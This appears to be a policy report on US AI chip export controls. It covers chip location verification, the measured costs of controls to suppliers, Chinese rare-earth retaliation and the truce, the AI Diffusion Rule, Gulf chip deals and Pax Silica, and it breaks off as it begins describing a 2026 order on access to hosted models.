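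The Chip Security Act, introduced in both houses of Congress in May 2025, would require location verification for controlled chips. As introduced, it gave the Commerce Department 180 days to impose the requirement, and required sellers to report credible information that a chip had been moved from its authorised location or tampered with. ETV Bharat reports that in November 2026 senators were still considering a proposal to track chips. Nvidia has developed optional location software, but it is of limited use against smugglers, who would not install it.

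Nvidia objects to mandatory tracking if it involves a way to control chips remotely. In August 2025 it argued that building "kill switches" and back doors into chips would make them vulnerable to hackers and hostile governments. This is a strong argument against remote shutdown but a weaker one against location checks, which time a signed reply from the chip and don't require the ability to turn it off. Foreign buyers may still doubt that an American chip that reports to an American company does nothing else. A Malaysian or Brazilian ministry could be as suspicious of the chips in its own data centres as Chinese officials were of the H20.

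A government could partly address this objection by running the trusted servers itself and telling the US government only which chips had failed the test. Publishing the verification software would let outsiders confirm what it collects. Neither measure would satisfy a country that refuses on principle to let a foreign government monitor equipment it has bought, but that country could still apply for ordinary licences.

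Even an imperfect check could stop smuggling much more cheaply than refusing sales. Suppose, for illustration, that a supplier earns $20,000 on each of 1,000 chips bound for Malaysia, and smugglers would divert 50 of them. Refusing the order would cost $20 million, or $400,000 per diverted chip. If checks cost $100 a chip and stop half of the diversion, they prevent 25 cases for $100,000, or $4,000 each. Refusing the order to stop the other 25 would then cost about $800,000 each, unless the supplier could sell the chips elsewhere.

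## What have the controls cost, and who has paid?

The examples so far use an assumed loss of $20,000 for each chip a supplier cannot sell. Researchers' estimates of the real losses include $130 billion in share value, $77 billion in sales and $14 billion in research. These figures measure different things, and a single lost customer can contribute to all of them.

Suppose a control costs an American company $100 million a year in sales that would have earned it $20 million in profit. If investors expect the loss to be permanent and discount future profits at 10 per cent a year, the company's market value falls by $200 million. If the company always spends 18 per cent of its revenue on research, its research budget shrinks by $18 million a year. Adding these numbers would count the same loss more than once, because the fall in market value is investors' estimate of the future profits that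 the lost sales would have brought.

Lost sales, falling share prices and lost research each fail to measure the loss to the country as a whole. Lost sales overstate it, as they did in estimates of the cost of the Cold War controls. Falling share prices do not include workers' losses. Lost research could matter more than its dollar value suggests if it allows foreign competitors to catch up.

### American suppliers

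The $130 billion estimate comes from Crosignani, Han and colleagues' *Securing Technological Leadership?* (2024), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. They recorded when BIS added Chinese organisations to the Entity List and two similar lists, and used a commercial database of business relationships to find those organisations' American suppliers. The share-price analysis covers 156 suppliers and 250 cases between 2010 and 2022 in which BIS listed one of their customers.

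In the 20 days after a listing, the suppliers' shares fell 2.5 per cent further than standard models of share prices predicted. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, or roughly $130 billion across all 156 suppliers. The total is rough because a few very large companies can dominate an average in dollars, and it combines losses from more than a decade.

The study behind the $130 billion figure measures the market's reaction to the listing of particular Chinese customers, many of them outside the chip industry. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* wrongly presents the figure as the reaction to the chip controls of 7 October 2022. CSIS has a more direct measure for those controls, an index of the 30 largest US chip companies, which fell by 8 per cent after the October 2022 announcement and by 3 per cent after the update a year later. The index later recovered, but the controls may still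 have had a cost, since demand for AI chips might have pushed it higher without them.

Crosignani and colleagues also compared the accounts of the affected suppliers with those of American companies of similar size in the same industry that exported to China but had no listed customers. The affected suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6 per cent and their workforce by 6.6 per cent relative to the others. Banks lent them less and charged them more. Their spending on buildings and equipment did not change significantly, which suggests that they expected to recover.

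The suppliers lost more business than the rules required. They ended 50 to 75 per cent more relationships with Chinese customers that BIS had not listed, and started 60 to 68 per cent fewer in China. They may have feared that these customers would resell to a listed company, or that BIS would list them next. Over the following three years, the suppliers did not make up for the loss with new customers in the United States or in friendly countries.

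The estimates from company accounts may be somewhat too high. When BIS listed a customer several times, the researchers included the case only if the first listing lowered the supplier's share price the most. This excluded 17 of the 156 cases, probably cases where the supplier lost little. The researchers say including them gives similar but less precise results.

The share-price data end in 2022, before the boom in AI chips, which is a bigger problem for applying the study to AI. The average supplier in the study apparently couldn't find other buyers for the products it was denied permission to sell, but Nvidia often could.

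*CTRL+EXP+DEL* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found similar side effects when the United States restricted exports to Russia in 2014. The affected American firms also exported less of their other products and sold less to other countries, and their average payroll fell. The share of US exports subject to controls doubled between 2010 and 2024, so more companies now risk such losses.

### Sales that other countries gained

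One country's export controls can simply move business to another country. Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026) tested this in *Throwing sand in the chips*, written for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. They used monthly data on exports of 32 types of chips, wafers and chipmaking equipment from the United States, the European Union and five Asian economies from January 2017 to August 2024.

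Researchers compared exports of controlled products to China with exports of the same products to other countries, and with exports to China of related products that the United States had not controlled. A worldwide chip shortage or a Chinese recession should therefore not distort the results much, but a Chinese subsidy specifically for the kinds of machine Washington had restricted could.

US chip exports to China fell by 21.6 to 36 per cent, depending on the method, though the lower estimate is only weakly significant. Bonnet and colleagues calculate that an export tax of about 4 to 7 per cent would have had the same effect. The trade codes also cover ordinary chips used in cars and washing machines, which is why the effect may seem small for a ban on the best chips.

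The figures also leave out some of what American companies lost, because trade data record where a product ships from, not who designed it. A chip that a Taiwanese foundry makes for Nvidia and ships straight to China counts as a Taiwanese export. Taiwan's chip exports to China fell by 25.8 per cent, and some of that lost revenue would probably have gone to American companies.

Equipment exports to China from countries other than the United States rose by 66 per cent, or about $11.45 billion, compared with the annual average before the controls. EU exports rose by 139 per cent, Singapore's by 94 per cent and Japan's by 65 per cent, while Taiwan's fell by 37.7 per cent.

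European and Japanese toolmakers therefore gained from a policy that the United States was urging their governments to join. China was buying many more machines, and companies outside the United States got nearly all of the extra orders. Their gains do not seem to have come mainly from existing American sales, since US equipment exports to China slipped only from $6.4 billion in 2022 to $5.9 billion in 2023, according to an estimate cited by CSIS.

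Much of this surge was probably stockpiling. Chinese chipmakers had good reason to buy early because they expected the Netherlands and Japan to introduce their own controls, which both did in 2023. Such early purchases do not add to sales in the long run. China was also subsidising new chip factories, which would have needed machines even without US controls. When Bonnet and colleagues adjusted more strictly for changes in demand, their estimate of the increase fell from 66 to about 37 per cent.

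The trade codes group the most advanced machines with older ones, so the surge does not prove that allies sold China machines the United States had refused to sell. Chinese customers reportedly ordered more of the older lithography machines that the Dutch company ASML could still sell them.

### The listed Chinese companies

The Entity List is meant to cause losses at the companies BIS puts on it, so those losses count as a benefit of the controls, not a cost. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) estimated them in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, a study for MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. They used the financial accounts of public and private Chinese companies from 2012 to 2024 to compare how companies fared after BIS listed them with how unlisted companies fared over the same period.

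Albertson and colleagues found that being placed on the Entity List reduced a Chinese company's revenue by 58 per cent, its assets by 36 per cent and its workforce by 33 per cent. Listing had no significant effect on the solvency ratio, a measure of whether a company can meet its debts. They conclude that listing makes Chinese companies smaller but does not usually put them out of business.

Some of the 58 per cent fall may reflect business that listed companies moved to new, unlisted ones, but the data do not show whether this happened. If a sister company took over a listed company's contracts and engineers, the listed company's revenue would collapse, but the Chinese military would still get what it ordered. BIS also selects companies in sensitive industries rather than at random, and some of them might have lost foreign customers anyway.

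The result seems to conflict with the New York Fed paper, in which listed Chinese companies replaced their American suppliers with Chinese ones and ended up with about as many suppliers as before. But that paper counted suppliers and didn't measure what the new ones delivered. A company that replaces a good American component with a worse Chinese one may lose customers even though it has the same number of suppliers.

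Some of the lost American business went to Chinese suppliers. *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect* (Liu, Ruan and Zheng, 2025) examines share prices from five days before a company's listing to five days after it. Shares in the company's American suppliers fell relative to the market, while shares in its Chinese suppliers rose. Profitability later increased at the Chinese suppliers and decreased at the American ones. The paper is marked "very preliminary", but its finding on American share prices matches the New York Fed's.

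### Has American research suffered?

The $77 billion and $14 billion figures come from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that wants minimal chip controls. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* models what would happen if American companies could sell China no chips, including ordinary ones that no control covers. ITIF calls this scenario hypothetical and also modelled milder ones.

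| Scenario | Share of China sales lost | Sales lost in the first year | Research lost | Chip-industry jobs lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List only | 10% | $7.7 billion | about $1 billion | over 8,000 |
| Partial decoupling | 25% | $19.2 billion | about $3 billion | about 20,000 |
| Half decoupling | 50% | $38.4 billion | about $7 billion | over 40,000 |
| Full decoupling | 100% | $76.7 billion | about $14 billion | over 80,000 |

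China bought about $151 billion of chips in 2024, and American companies supplied 50.7 per cent of them, or $77 billion. American chip companies spent 17.7 per cent of their revenue on research that year. At that rate, $77 billion in sales would fund about $14 billion of research. ITIF then divides the lost sales among foreign competitors according to their current strengths. Chinese chipmakers would gain only $9 billion, less than South Korean, European, Taiwanese or Japanese companies.

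The model assumes that companies cut research in proportion to sales. ITIF considers this cautious because companies usually cut research by more when revenue falls. But a company that is growing quickly elsewhere may not cut it at all. The model therefore shows how much companies could lose in the Chinese market, but it doesn't measure the effect of the existing controls.

CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* found no substantial evidence of harm. It compared research spending by the 30 companies in a leading index of chip shares in the two years before and after each set of controls. Spending rose by 68 per cent at companies affected by the October 2022 controls and by 27 per cent at the others. After BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, spending rose by about 30 per cent in both groups.

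The 68 per cent figure reflects the AI boom more than the controls. As CSIS points out, the companies that lost Chinese sales in 2022 were largely those selling to AI data centres, so they also had the fastest-growing customers elsewhere. The sample is small, and CSIS classified companies as affected according to what they told investors. It also chose companies that were in the index in September 2024, near the end of the period, so it could have missed any that did badly enough to drop out. The study is decent evidence that leading American chip companies have not cut their research spending, but it can't show whether they would have spent even more with full access to China.

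Liu, Ruan and Zheng found that the patents of American suppliers to listed Chinese companies became less valuable and attracted fewer citations. This is less comforting than the CSIS finding, but both could be true, because CSIS measured spending by large chip companies and Liu's team measured patent quality at a wider range of suppliers. Nvidia can replace Chinese customers with American ones, but a company that makes specialised components for Huawei may have no other buyers, and so less reason to improve its products.

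### Has Chinese research benefited?

The controls may also have reduced the United States' lead by prompting Chinese companies to do more research. The most careful evidence comes from Liu and colleagues' study of a 2007 US rule, which found that research spending rose by nearly half. The study is persuasive because it compares Chinese importers of the 59 controlled categories of goods with importers of 18 other categories that BIS had proposed to control but dropped after a review.

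Importers of controlled goods applied for 41.3 per cent more patents than before, relative to the comparison group. The effect on their Chinese suppliers was larger but narrower, with applications for patents related to the controlled goods rising by 361 per cent. That rise was probably from a low base, since the chance that a supplier applied for any such patent in a given year rose by only 4.4 percentage points.

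But the same study shows that the rule kept goods out of China. The affected companies' imports of controlled goods from the United States fell by 89.5 per cent, and their worldwide imports of those goods fell by 55.4 per cent. Other countries did not fill the gap, whereas they did for chipmaking equipment after 2022. One likely reason is that Chinese buyers in 2023 expected allied controls and hurried to buy equipment before those controls took effect.

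The comparison is imperfect because BIS chose which goods to drop partly based on how useful they were to the military and whether China could get them elsewhere. Importers of the dropped goods may therefore have had less reason to do their own research anyway. A patent application also doesn't guarantee a working substitute, as Huawei's continuing shortage of advanced memory shows. Still, the study makes it hard to argue that a control has no effect on the target's research, and any such effect should be counted in the cost of a control meant to last for decades.

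### Retaliation and the truce

China has also imposed costs. In May 2023 it barred the American memory-chip maker Micron from parts of its market, saying the company had failed a security review. Micron's revenue fell 49 per cent that financial year. CSIS suggests that the ban contributed to the fall, but it can't have contributed much, because the year ended about three months after the ban and memory prices had slumped worldwide.

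China's control of minerals gives it much more leverage. China produces about 90 per cent of the world's gallium and 60 per cent of its germanium, both of which are used in chips, and it restricted exports of them in July 2023. In December 2024, the same month the United States restricted high-bandwidth memory, China banned most exports of both metals to the United States, along with antimony and some very hard industrial materials. In April 2025 it restricted several rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets, motors and many weapons.

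The most serious confrontation began in late September 2025, when BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended the Entity List to foreign companies at least half owned by listed ones. Listed owners' stakes are added together. If one listed company owns 30 per cent of a factory and another owns 20 per cent, the factory faces the same restrictions as those owners, according to The National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026). Exporters therefore have to find out who owns their customers as well as check names against the list.

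Ten days later, China announced much broader controls on rare earths, lithium batteries and industrial diamonds. The controls covered foreign products in which Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of the value, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025). For example, $30 of Chinese rare earths would have brought a $30,000 machine under Chinese licensing. The usual American threshold for foreign goods with controlled US parts is 25 per cent.

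President Trump threatened a 100 per cent tariff on Chinese goods and a ban on exports of critical software. He and President Xi then agreed to a truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. According to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026), the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule, and in exchange China suspended its rare-earth restrictions.

The truce left China's rare-earth controls of April 2025 in force. *Çin İhracat Kontrol Önlemlerini Askıya Aldı* (2025), a Turkish-language report by China's Xinhua news agency, lists the six announcements that China suspended, all of which date from October 2025. Two days after that suspension, China separately suspended its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the US, according to Newsmax's *China Suspends Ban on Exports of Gallium, Germanium, Antimony to US* (2025).

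All these suspensions were due to end in November 2026, and both governments extended them by about two months.

| Measure | Introduced | Original end of suspension | New end of suspension |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Affiliates Rule | September 2025 | 9 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
| China's wider controls on rare earths, batteries and diamonds | October 2025 | 10 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
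| China's ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States | December 2024 | 27 November 2026 | 27 January 2027 |

In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced an extension of the truce. On 9 November, China extended its pause on the wider controls, as The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reported, and BIS extended its pause on the Affiliates Rule. BIS did not withdraw or change the rule, according to Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026), so it will take effect in January unless BIS acts again.

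A week later the United States issued its rule on remote access to AI chips. Chinese officials had warned they might take countermeasures against American restrictions, and South Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers suspended some shipments to Chinese customers. China nevertheless extended the suspension of its ban on gallium and germanium exports on 24 November, according to BOL News' *China extends key mineral export relief in U.S. trade dispute* (2026).

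China did not explain its restraint. It may have wanted to protect the talks, since Xi and Trump had met the week before and expected to meet again in mid-December. Trump had also moved to reinstate Jensen Huang, who supports chip sales to China, after Huang abruptly resigned from Nvidia. Or China may be waiting, since all its suspensions end in January.

### Would China have retaliated anyway?

The timing suggests that American controls provoked at least some of China's retaliation. China banned gallium and germanium exports to the United States in the same month that Washington significantly tightened its chip controls, and announced its widest rare-earth controls just after the Affiliates Rule. It then agreed to suspend those controls in a deal that also suspended the Affiliates Rule, which suggests that the rule was one of its grievances.

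But China has also used minerals in disputes that had nothing to do with chips. In 2010 it cut rare-earth exports during a dispute with Japan over the Senkaku Islands. It introduced its April 2025 controls within days of Trump announcing sweeping tariffs. Its October 2025 package covered so many materials and technologies that officials had probably been preparing it well before the Affiliates Rule appeared.

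China would probably have developed this weapon even without chip controls, because it is also useful against tariffs, sanctions and territorial claims. The controls seem to have affected when China used it and what it asked for in return. If so, the controls are responsible for only part of the cost of retaliation. That part is larger for a new control that surprises China during a truce than for one it has already adapted to.

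Restricting rare earth exports also hurts China, because each cutoff gives foreign buyers another reason to find other sources. A study by Alfaro and colleagues, cited by Liu and colleagues, found that the 2010 export cuts increased innovation outside China in industries that depend on rare earths, and encouraged alternative supply. This may be one reason Beijing has preferred to keep its widest controls suspended and use them as a threat.

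The clearest concession the United States has made for the truce so far is suspending the Affiliates Rule. While BIS keeps it suspended, a listed company can keep buying American technology through an unlisted subsidiary, provided the subsidiary really is the end user and no other control applies. Albertson and colleagues could not observe this kind of workaround in their data.

The exchange may also weaken the American legal position. US officials said in September 2026 that they had kept security-related export controls out of that month's trade talks, but in the Busan deal they had temporarily traded away at least one such control. China could cite this at the WTO as evidence that Washington uses export controls as bargaining chips. The United States could answer that the trade also served its security, because its weapons makers need rare earths.

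## Can trade stay open among trusted partners?

The main proposal for combining free trade with export controls is a group of trusted countries that would sell chips to one another freely and apply the same controls to outsiders. This would avoid the largest cost of the Cold War controls, lost business with friendly countries. In January 2025 the United States adopted a detailed version of this idea, the AI Diffusion Rule, but never enforced it. It has since relied on looser arrangements.

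### How the AI Diffusion Rule worked

The Biden administration issued the rule a week before leaving office. It required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world and set different terms for three groups of countries. Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* (2025) lists 19 low-risk destinations, 25 embargoed ones, including China, and a middle tier of all other countries.

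The low-risk group was the United States and 18 partners, including Japan, Taiwan, Britain and Germany. Buyers there could get unlimited chips if their ultimate parent company was also in the group. Buyers in embargoed countries could expect a refusal. Buyers in the middle tier, which included India, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland and Poland, had several ways to get chips. BIS (2025) set the limits in total processing performance (TPP), and the table converts them into numbers of Nvidia H100s.

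| Route for chips going to the middle tier | Limit (TPP) | Roughly how many H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, no licence | 26.9 million per company per year | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licences | 790 million per country for 2025–2027 | 50,000 |
| Ordinary licences, if the government signed an agreement with Washington | Up to 1.58 billion per country | 100,000 |
| Approved national operator | 5.06 billion per company per country by 2027 | 320,000 |
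| Approved universal operator | 7% of the company's AI computing in any one country, 25% in the whole tier | Depends on the company |

The 50,000-chip cap was less strict than it looked. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that small orders and chips for approved operators did not count towards it. Three approved national operators in India could together have installed 960,000 H100s by 2027. But a company from a middle-tier country could be approved only if its government had reached an arrangement with the United States.

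Universal status was for companies headquartered in the low-risk group. An American cloud company with this status and the equivalent of 2 million H100s could have put up to 500,000 of them in the middle tier, including up to 140,000 in Brazil, and would have had to keep at least 1 million in the United States.

In return, operators accepted close supervision. They had to meet the security standard that US agencies require for their most sensitive unclassified cloud data, and pay an accredited auditor to confirm it every year. Server rooms could not have windows. Operators had to remove Chinese AI chips and advanced Chinese networking equipment from their supply chains, and report twice a year how many chips they had and where. National operators also had to list their customers and show that they could verify the chips were still in the country, for example by timing signals to nearby servers.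 BIS could inspect records on site and revoke the status of a company that broke the terms.

The rule also limited how approved operators could use the chips. They could run models for customers in the middle tier, but could not train the most advanced closed models there without permission. They could adapt such a model using up to a quarter of the computing used to train it originally.

### The arguments over the rule

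The rule's supporters saw it as a way to open trade. Most chip orders were small, according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and universities and hospitals could now place them without waiting for a licence. This was an improvement only in the minority of middle-tier countries, such as the United Arab Emirates, where every such order had already needed one. Large operators would get a single approval instead of a separate decision on each shipment. The rule also rewarded cooperation by letting a government double its country's cap if it brought its export controls into line with American ones.

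Companies in most middle-tier countries, however, had been able to buy these chips without a licence, so any cap was a new restriction for them. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told the Senate that the rule signalled to 120 nations that they might not be able to rely on the United States for AI, according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. Nvidia and AMD argued that it would push some of those countries towards Chinese suppliers, but some AI companies supported the rule.

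The chipmakers' warning was weak in the short run, since Huawei cannot make enough AI chips even for China. It was stronger over a decade, because a government planning data centres in 2025 had to consider what it could buy in 2035, and BIS had set caps only up to 2027.

The European Commission objected to second-tier status for many EU countries. Only ten of the EU's 27 members were in the low-risk group, so a company that could install chips freely in Berlin might have needed a licence to install them in Warsaw. That was a serious problem for the EU's single market. The rule also gave governments a way to raise their caps but no procedure for joining the top group, so Poland could not find out what it would have to do to be treated like Germany.

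### An unenforced rule

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. The rule remained in the regulations for another 18 months. In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, considered whether the announcement complied with a statute that requires agencies to send new rules to Congress. According to the law firm Pillsbury, GAO decided that the announcement of non-enforcement was itself such a rule and that BIS had not sent it. GAO did not rule on the planned rescission because the Commerce Department had not yet taken the formal steps.

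Commerce meanwhile drafted a replacement, which it withdrew in March 2026. The draft set terms by the size of the order, according to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*. Orders of up to 1,000 Nvidia GB300s would get quick approval. Buyers placing larger orders would have to disclose how they used the chips and admit American inspectors. A company that wanted 200,000 or more in one country would have to invest in American data centres, and its government would have to negotiate with Washington. At about 54,000 TPP a chip, 200,000 GB300s equal about 680,000 H100s, twice what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed an approved national operator by 2027.

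The November 2026 rule on remote access finally rescinded the Diffusion Rule and went back to licensing by country. Most countries in the Diffusion Rule's middle tier now face no cap, but the five that BIS added to the licensing list, including Malaysia, are worse off than they would have been under that rule. A Malaysian company could have bought 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, and now needs a licence to buy even one. It also can't apply to become an approved operator, because BIS abolished that status for data centres, as Holland & Knight note. An American cloud company in Malaysia can import the same chips without a licence if its supplier reports them.

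### Export packages

The Trump administration's approach relies more on promotion. Under the American AI Exports Program, groups of companies propose packages that combine chips, data systems, models, security and applications, and the government helps to sell the ones it selects. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program*, at least 51 per cent of the value of the hardware should be American, and foreign companies can take part unless they are in China or under Chinese ownership or control.

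Under the American AI Exports Program, a foreign buyer gets a complete system from suppliers that the U.S. government has already vetted. The sellers get diplomatic help, priority in export licence reviews and better access to federal loans, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026). The sellers also make most of the promises, because their proposals must explain how they will handle cybersecurity, end use and export controls. Commerce reviews these plans when it selects a package. After that, the main check is the ordinary export licence, where one is required.

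By mid-November 2026 the Commerce Department had selected 33 packages and planned to take applications for specific foreign deals from 30 November, according to 财联社's *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案* (2026), a Chinese news report. The packages are offers, so their number does not show how much trade they will add. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn that the government could approve deals that companies would make anyway. The selection criteria partly address this by favouring markets where American support could decide whether a buyer chooses American or Chinese technology, although every applicant has a reason to claim that its market is one of them.

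### The Gulf agreements

The Gulf states have secured much larger chip allowances by negotiating directly. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced an AI partnership, including plans for a five-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. That November, the US Commerce Department allowed the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy up to 35,000 GB300s each. Measured by total processing performance, each allowance equals about 120,000 H100s, more than double the Diffusion Rule's ordinary cap for a whole country.

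The two companies promised to meet security and reporting requirements, which BIS can enforce by refusing further licences. Outsiders can't judge how strict the requirements are, because the detailed conditions are confidential. The licences for both countries also reportedly required a dollar of investment in American AI infrastructure for every dollar spent at home. Tom's Hardware says similar terms elsewhere would double a buyer's costs. This overstates the burden, because the buyer would own a share of an American data centre and earn money from it. The buyer would lose only the extra return it could have earned by investing elsewhere.

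Requiring matching investment does not stop diversion. A company that has paid for a data centre in Texas can still rent its chips in Riyadh to a customer the controls are meant to exclude. The requirement also makes access depend partly on wealth. Kenya or Bangladesh could not match the investment, however carefully they guarded their chips.

### Pax Silica

Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of minerals, chips and computing power, is the group that most resembles a trusted circle. Jacob Helberg, the official in charge, called it a "coalition of capabilities", according to Semafor's *Qatar and UAE join Trump administration’s Pax Silica agreement* (2026), meaning that membership depends on a country's industries. Mondaq's *A Pax Silica Cheat Sheet For Business Cocktails And Other Occasions* counts 24 signatories. Taiwan takes part without having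 signed. Indonesia is not a member, despite its large reserves of nickel and silica sand.

Members mainly receive help with trading, rather than a right to trade. In June 2026 Helberg announced Pax Pass, a scheme to speed AI-related cargo through Panama by checking it in advance, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). In August the State Department launched a programme to speed up trade in AI-related goods with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026).

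On 15 November, the United States and nine partners signed a declaration of general promises, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces. They agreed on what counts as sensitive technology, reaffirmed that they would cooperate in enforcing their own policies, and resolved to set up working groups. The declaration has no common control list, no inspections and no penalty for a member that does nothing. The Netherlands, which makes the most advanced lithography machines, did not sign.

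A country can belong to Pax Silica and still not be trusted with chips. Singapore signed, but BIS (2026) announced a remote-access rule that named it as a diversion risk and would require licences for its chip imports. The United Arab Emirates also signed, and most of its chip imports need licences too.

This may be sensible, since a country that is an excellent source of minerals can still be poor at safeguarding processors. But a trusted group is attractive because members get freer trade in return for helping with enforcement, and this group lacks that exchange. Singapore, for example, has promised to cooperate on enforcement but has not received freer trade in return.

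### Agreeing on controls without Wassenaar

A trusted group also needs a way to decide what to control. The Wassenaar Arrangement was meant to provide one, but it changes its list only by consensus, and Russia is a member. Since invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia has blocked most proposed additions. CoCom never had this problem because its target, the Soviet Union, was not a member.

Governments have responded by negotiating in smaller groups and then changing their national laws. In January 2023 the United States, the Netherlands and Japan reportedly reached an unpublished understanding on chipmaking equipment. Japan added 23 types of equipment to its control list that July. The Netherlands began requiring licences for advanced immersion lithography machines in September, and a year later it took over licensing two older models that Washington had been controlling. Neither country's rules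 single out China by name.

This method is quick and no adversary can veto it. However, the three governments make their own licensing decisions, so if Japan refuses to license a tool for a Chinese factory, the factory may get a similar one from a Dutch company. The governments also have to bargain again over each new item. When one government's companies stand to lose much more than the others', as ASML did, that government can hold out for narrower terms.

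The European Union's dual-use regulation, adopted in 2021, gives the 27 members a common control list and lets most listed goods move between them without a licence. National authorities decide on exports to the rest of the world. A member can also control an unlisted item for reasons of public security. Once the Commission has published that national control, authorities elsewhere in the EU can require a licence for the same item. This makes it harder for an exporter to avoid a Dutch control, for example, by shipping from Belgium.

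For years the EU's common list followed Wassenaar's. But in September 2025 the Commission added quantum computers, some chipmaking equipment and certain advanced chips, which Wassenaar's members had been unable to agree to control. It relied on commitments that the EU's members had made to like-minded countries.

Shared controls can then make trade freer. Since September 2024, BIS has let American companies export certain quantum and chipmaking items without a licence to countries with equivalent controls. This arrangement is narrow and does not cover AI chips. But it comes closer to a trusted group than Pax Silica does, because a government knows which law it has to pass and what its companies will get in return.

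### Outside the circle

Countries outside these arrangements complain mainly about dependence. They must build hospital software, banks and public services on chips whose supply an American official can restrict. A&O Shearman points out that under the November rule, the Commerce Secretary can add more countries to the licensing list after consulting one other senior official. A country could face import restrictions because smugglers have started using its ports, even if its government has done nothing wrong.

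The Diffusion Rule would also have restricted some kinds of access more than others. A company in Brazil could have used an American model, but training a rival model in Brazil would have been very hard. The White House described keeping the most advanced training "at home" as one of the rule's benefits. That is a defensible security policy, but a Brazilian minister could reasonably see it as industrial policy too.

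China has taken up these complaints at the United Nations. In December 2021 the General Assembly voted 78 to 53 to adopt a Chinese resolution on the peaceful uses of technology. The resolution urged governments to lift restrictions that conflict with their treaty obligations, and asked for a wider debate on export controls. The United States and most of its allies voted against it. They argued that existing controls allow peaceful trade, and feared that the resolution would weaken groups such as Wassenaar. China also restricts its own exports of rare earths, which weakens its case.

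Supporters of a right to peaceful uses often cite the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which affirms a right to civilian nuclear technology for members that renounce nuclear weapons and accept inspections. No treaty creates a similar right for AI, so a country that opened every data centre to inspectors would still have no right to buy chips. Such a treaty would also be harder to write, because inspectors can measure enriched uranium but can't easily tell what an AI chip is being used for.

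Many governments are investing in their own AI. Brazil announced a plan in 2024 to spend 23 billion reais over several years, and the EU wants to build "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Such projects make a country less dependent on foreign cloud companies and models, but mostly leave it dependent on American chips. Using Chinese chips instead carries its own risk. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that a national AI project would use 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips, just after BIS had warned that using them might break American law. Her office withdrew the remarks within a day or so.

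### Does a trusted group stop diversion or move it?

Restricting exports to some countries gives smugglers a reason to route goods through others. In October 2023 the United States extended its licensing requirement for chip exports to China to about 40 more countries. Most of the large smuggling cases since then have involved Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, none of which was on the list. This is consistent with smugglers having moved to avoid the controls, but does not prove it. Those countries also have large data-centre industries, which make big orders look normal, and investigators may have found more cases there because they looked harder.

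The high price of chips in China makes it likely that smugglers blocked in one country will move to another. A server with eight H200s cost about $900,000 in China in October 2026. If the same server costs $300,000 elsewhere, a smuggler can make up to $600,000 on it before expenses. Setting up another company in another country costs very little by comparison.

Suppose smugglers send 100,000 chips a year to China through the five newly listed countries, and licensing stops 80,000 of them. If the smugglers reroute three-quarters of those through India or the Philippines, licensing keeps only 20,000 chips out of China. If they reroute only a quarter, it keeps out 60,000. These numbers are invented, but they show why counting the chips stopped in Malaysia would exaggerate the benefit.

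The Diffusion Rule addressed this by leaving no country outside the licensing system. Its weakness was the exception for small orders. About 82 front companies buying 1,700 H100s each could have obtained 140,000 chips without a licence, as many as smugglers brought into China in 2024 according to the Center for a New American Security's median estimate. BIS tried to prevent this by counting orders from companies with the same ultimate parent together and requiring notice before any shipment above 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s. BIS would have known the buyers' names, but someone would still have had to investigate them.

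A company's location in a trusted country is also weak evidence that the company is reliable. American prosecutors allege that a founder of Super Micro, which is based in California, helped to divert servers to China. A data centre in Norway can also rent its chips to a Chinese developer without moving them. Checks on operators and chips deal with these cases better than a list of countries can. The Diffusion Rule's approved operators would have faced such checks wherever they built. The November rule covers renting everywhere but has no general system for approving operators that prove reliable.

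BIS has few officers abroad, so most enforcement abroad falls to local police, customs officers and trade ministries. Malaysia has introduced its own permits for American AI chips, and Singapore has prosecuted suspected smugglers for fraud. Both countries ended up on the licensing list anyway. If a published test let countries with good enforcement leave the list, their governments would have a stronger reason to keep funding that enforcement.

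## Can access to a hosted model be controlled as an export?

Country lists and operator checks determine who can get chips. In June 2026 the US government went further and issued an order under export law to control who could query a finished AI model. It withdrew the order after 18 days, before any court had ruled on its legality.

### The order of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5, meant for the general public, came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block apparent requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners in a scheme called Project Glasswing, to find and fix software flaws.

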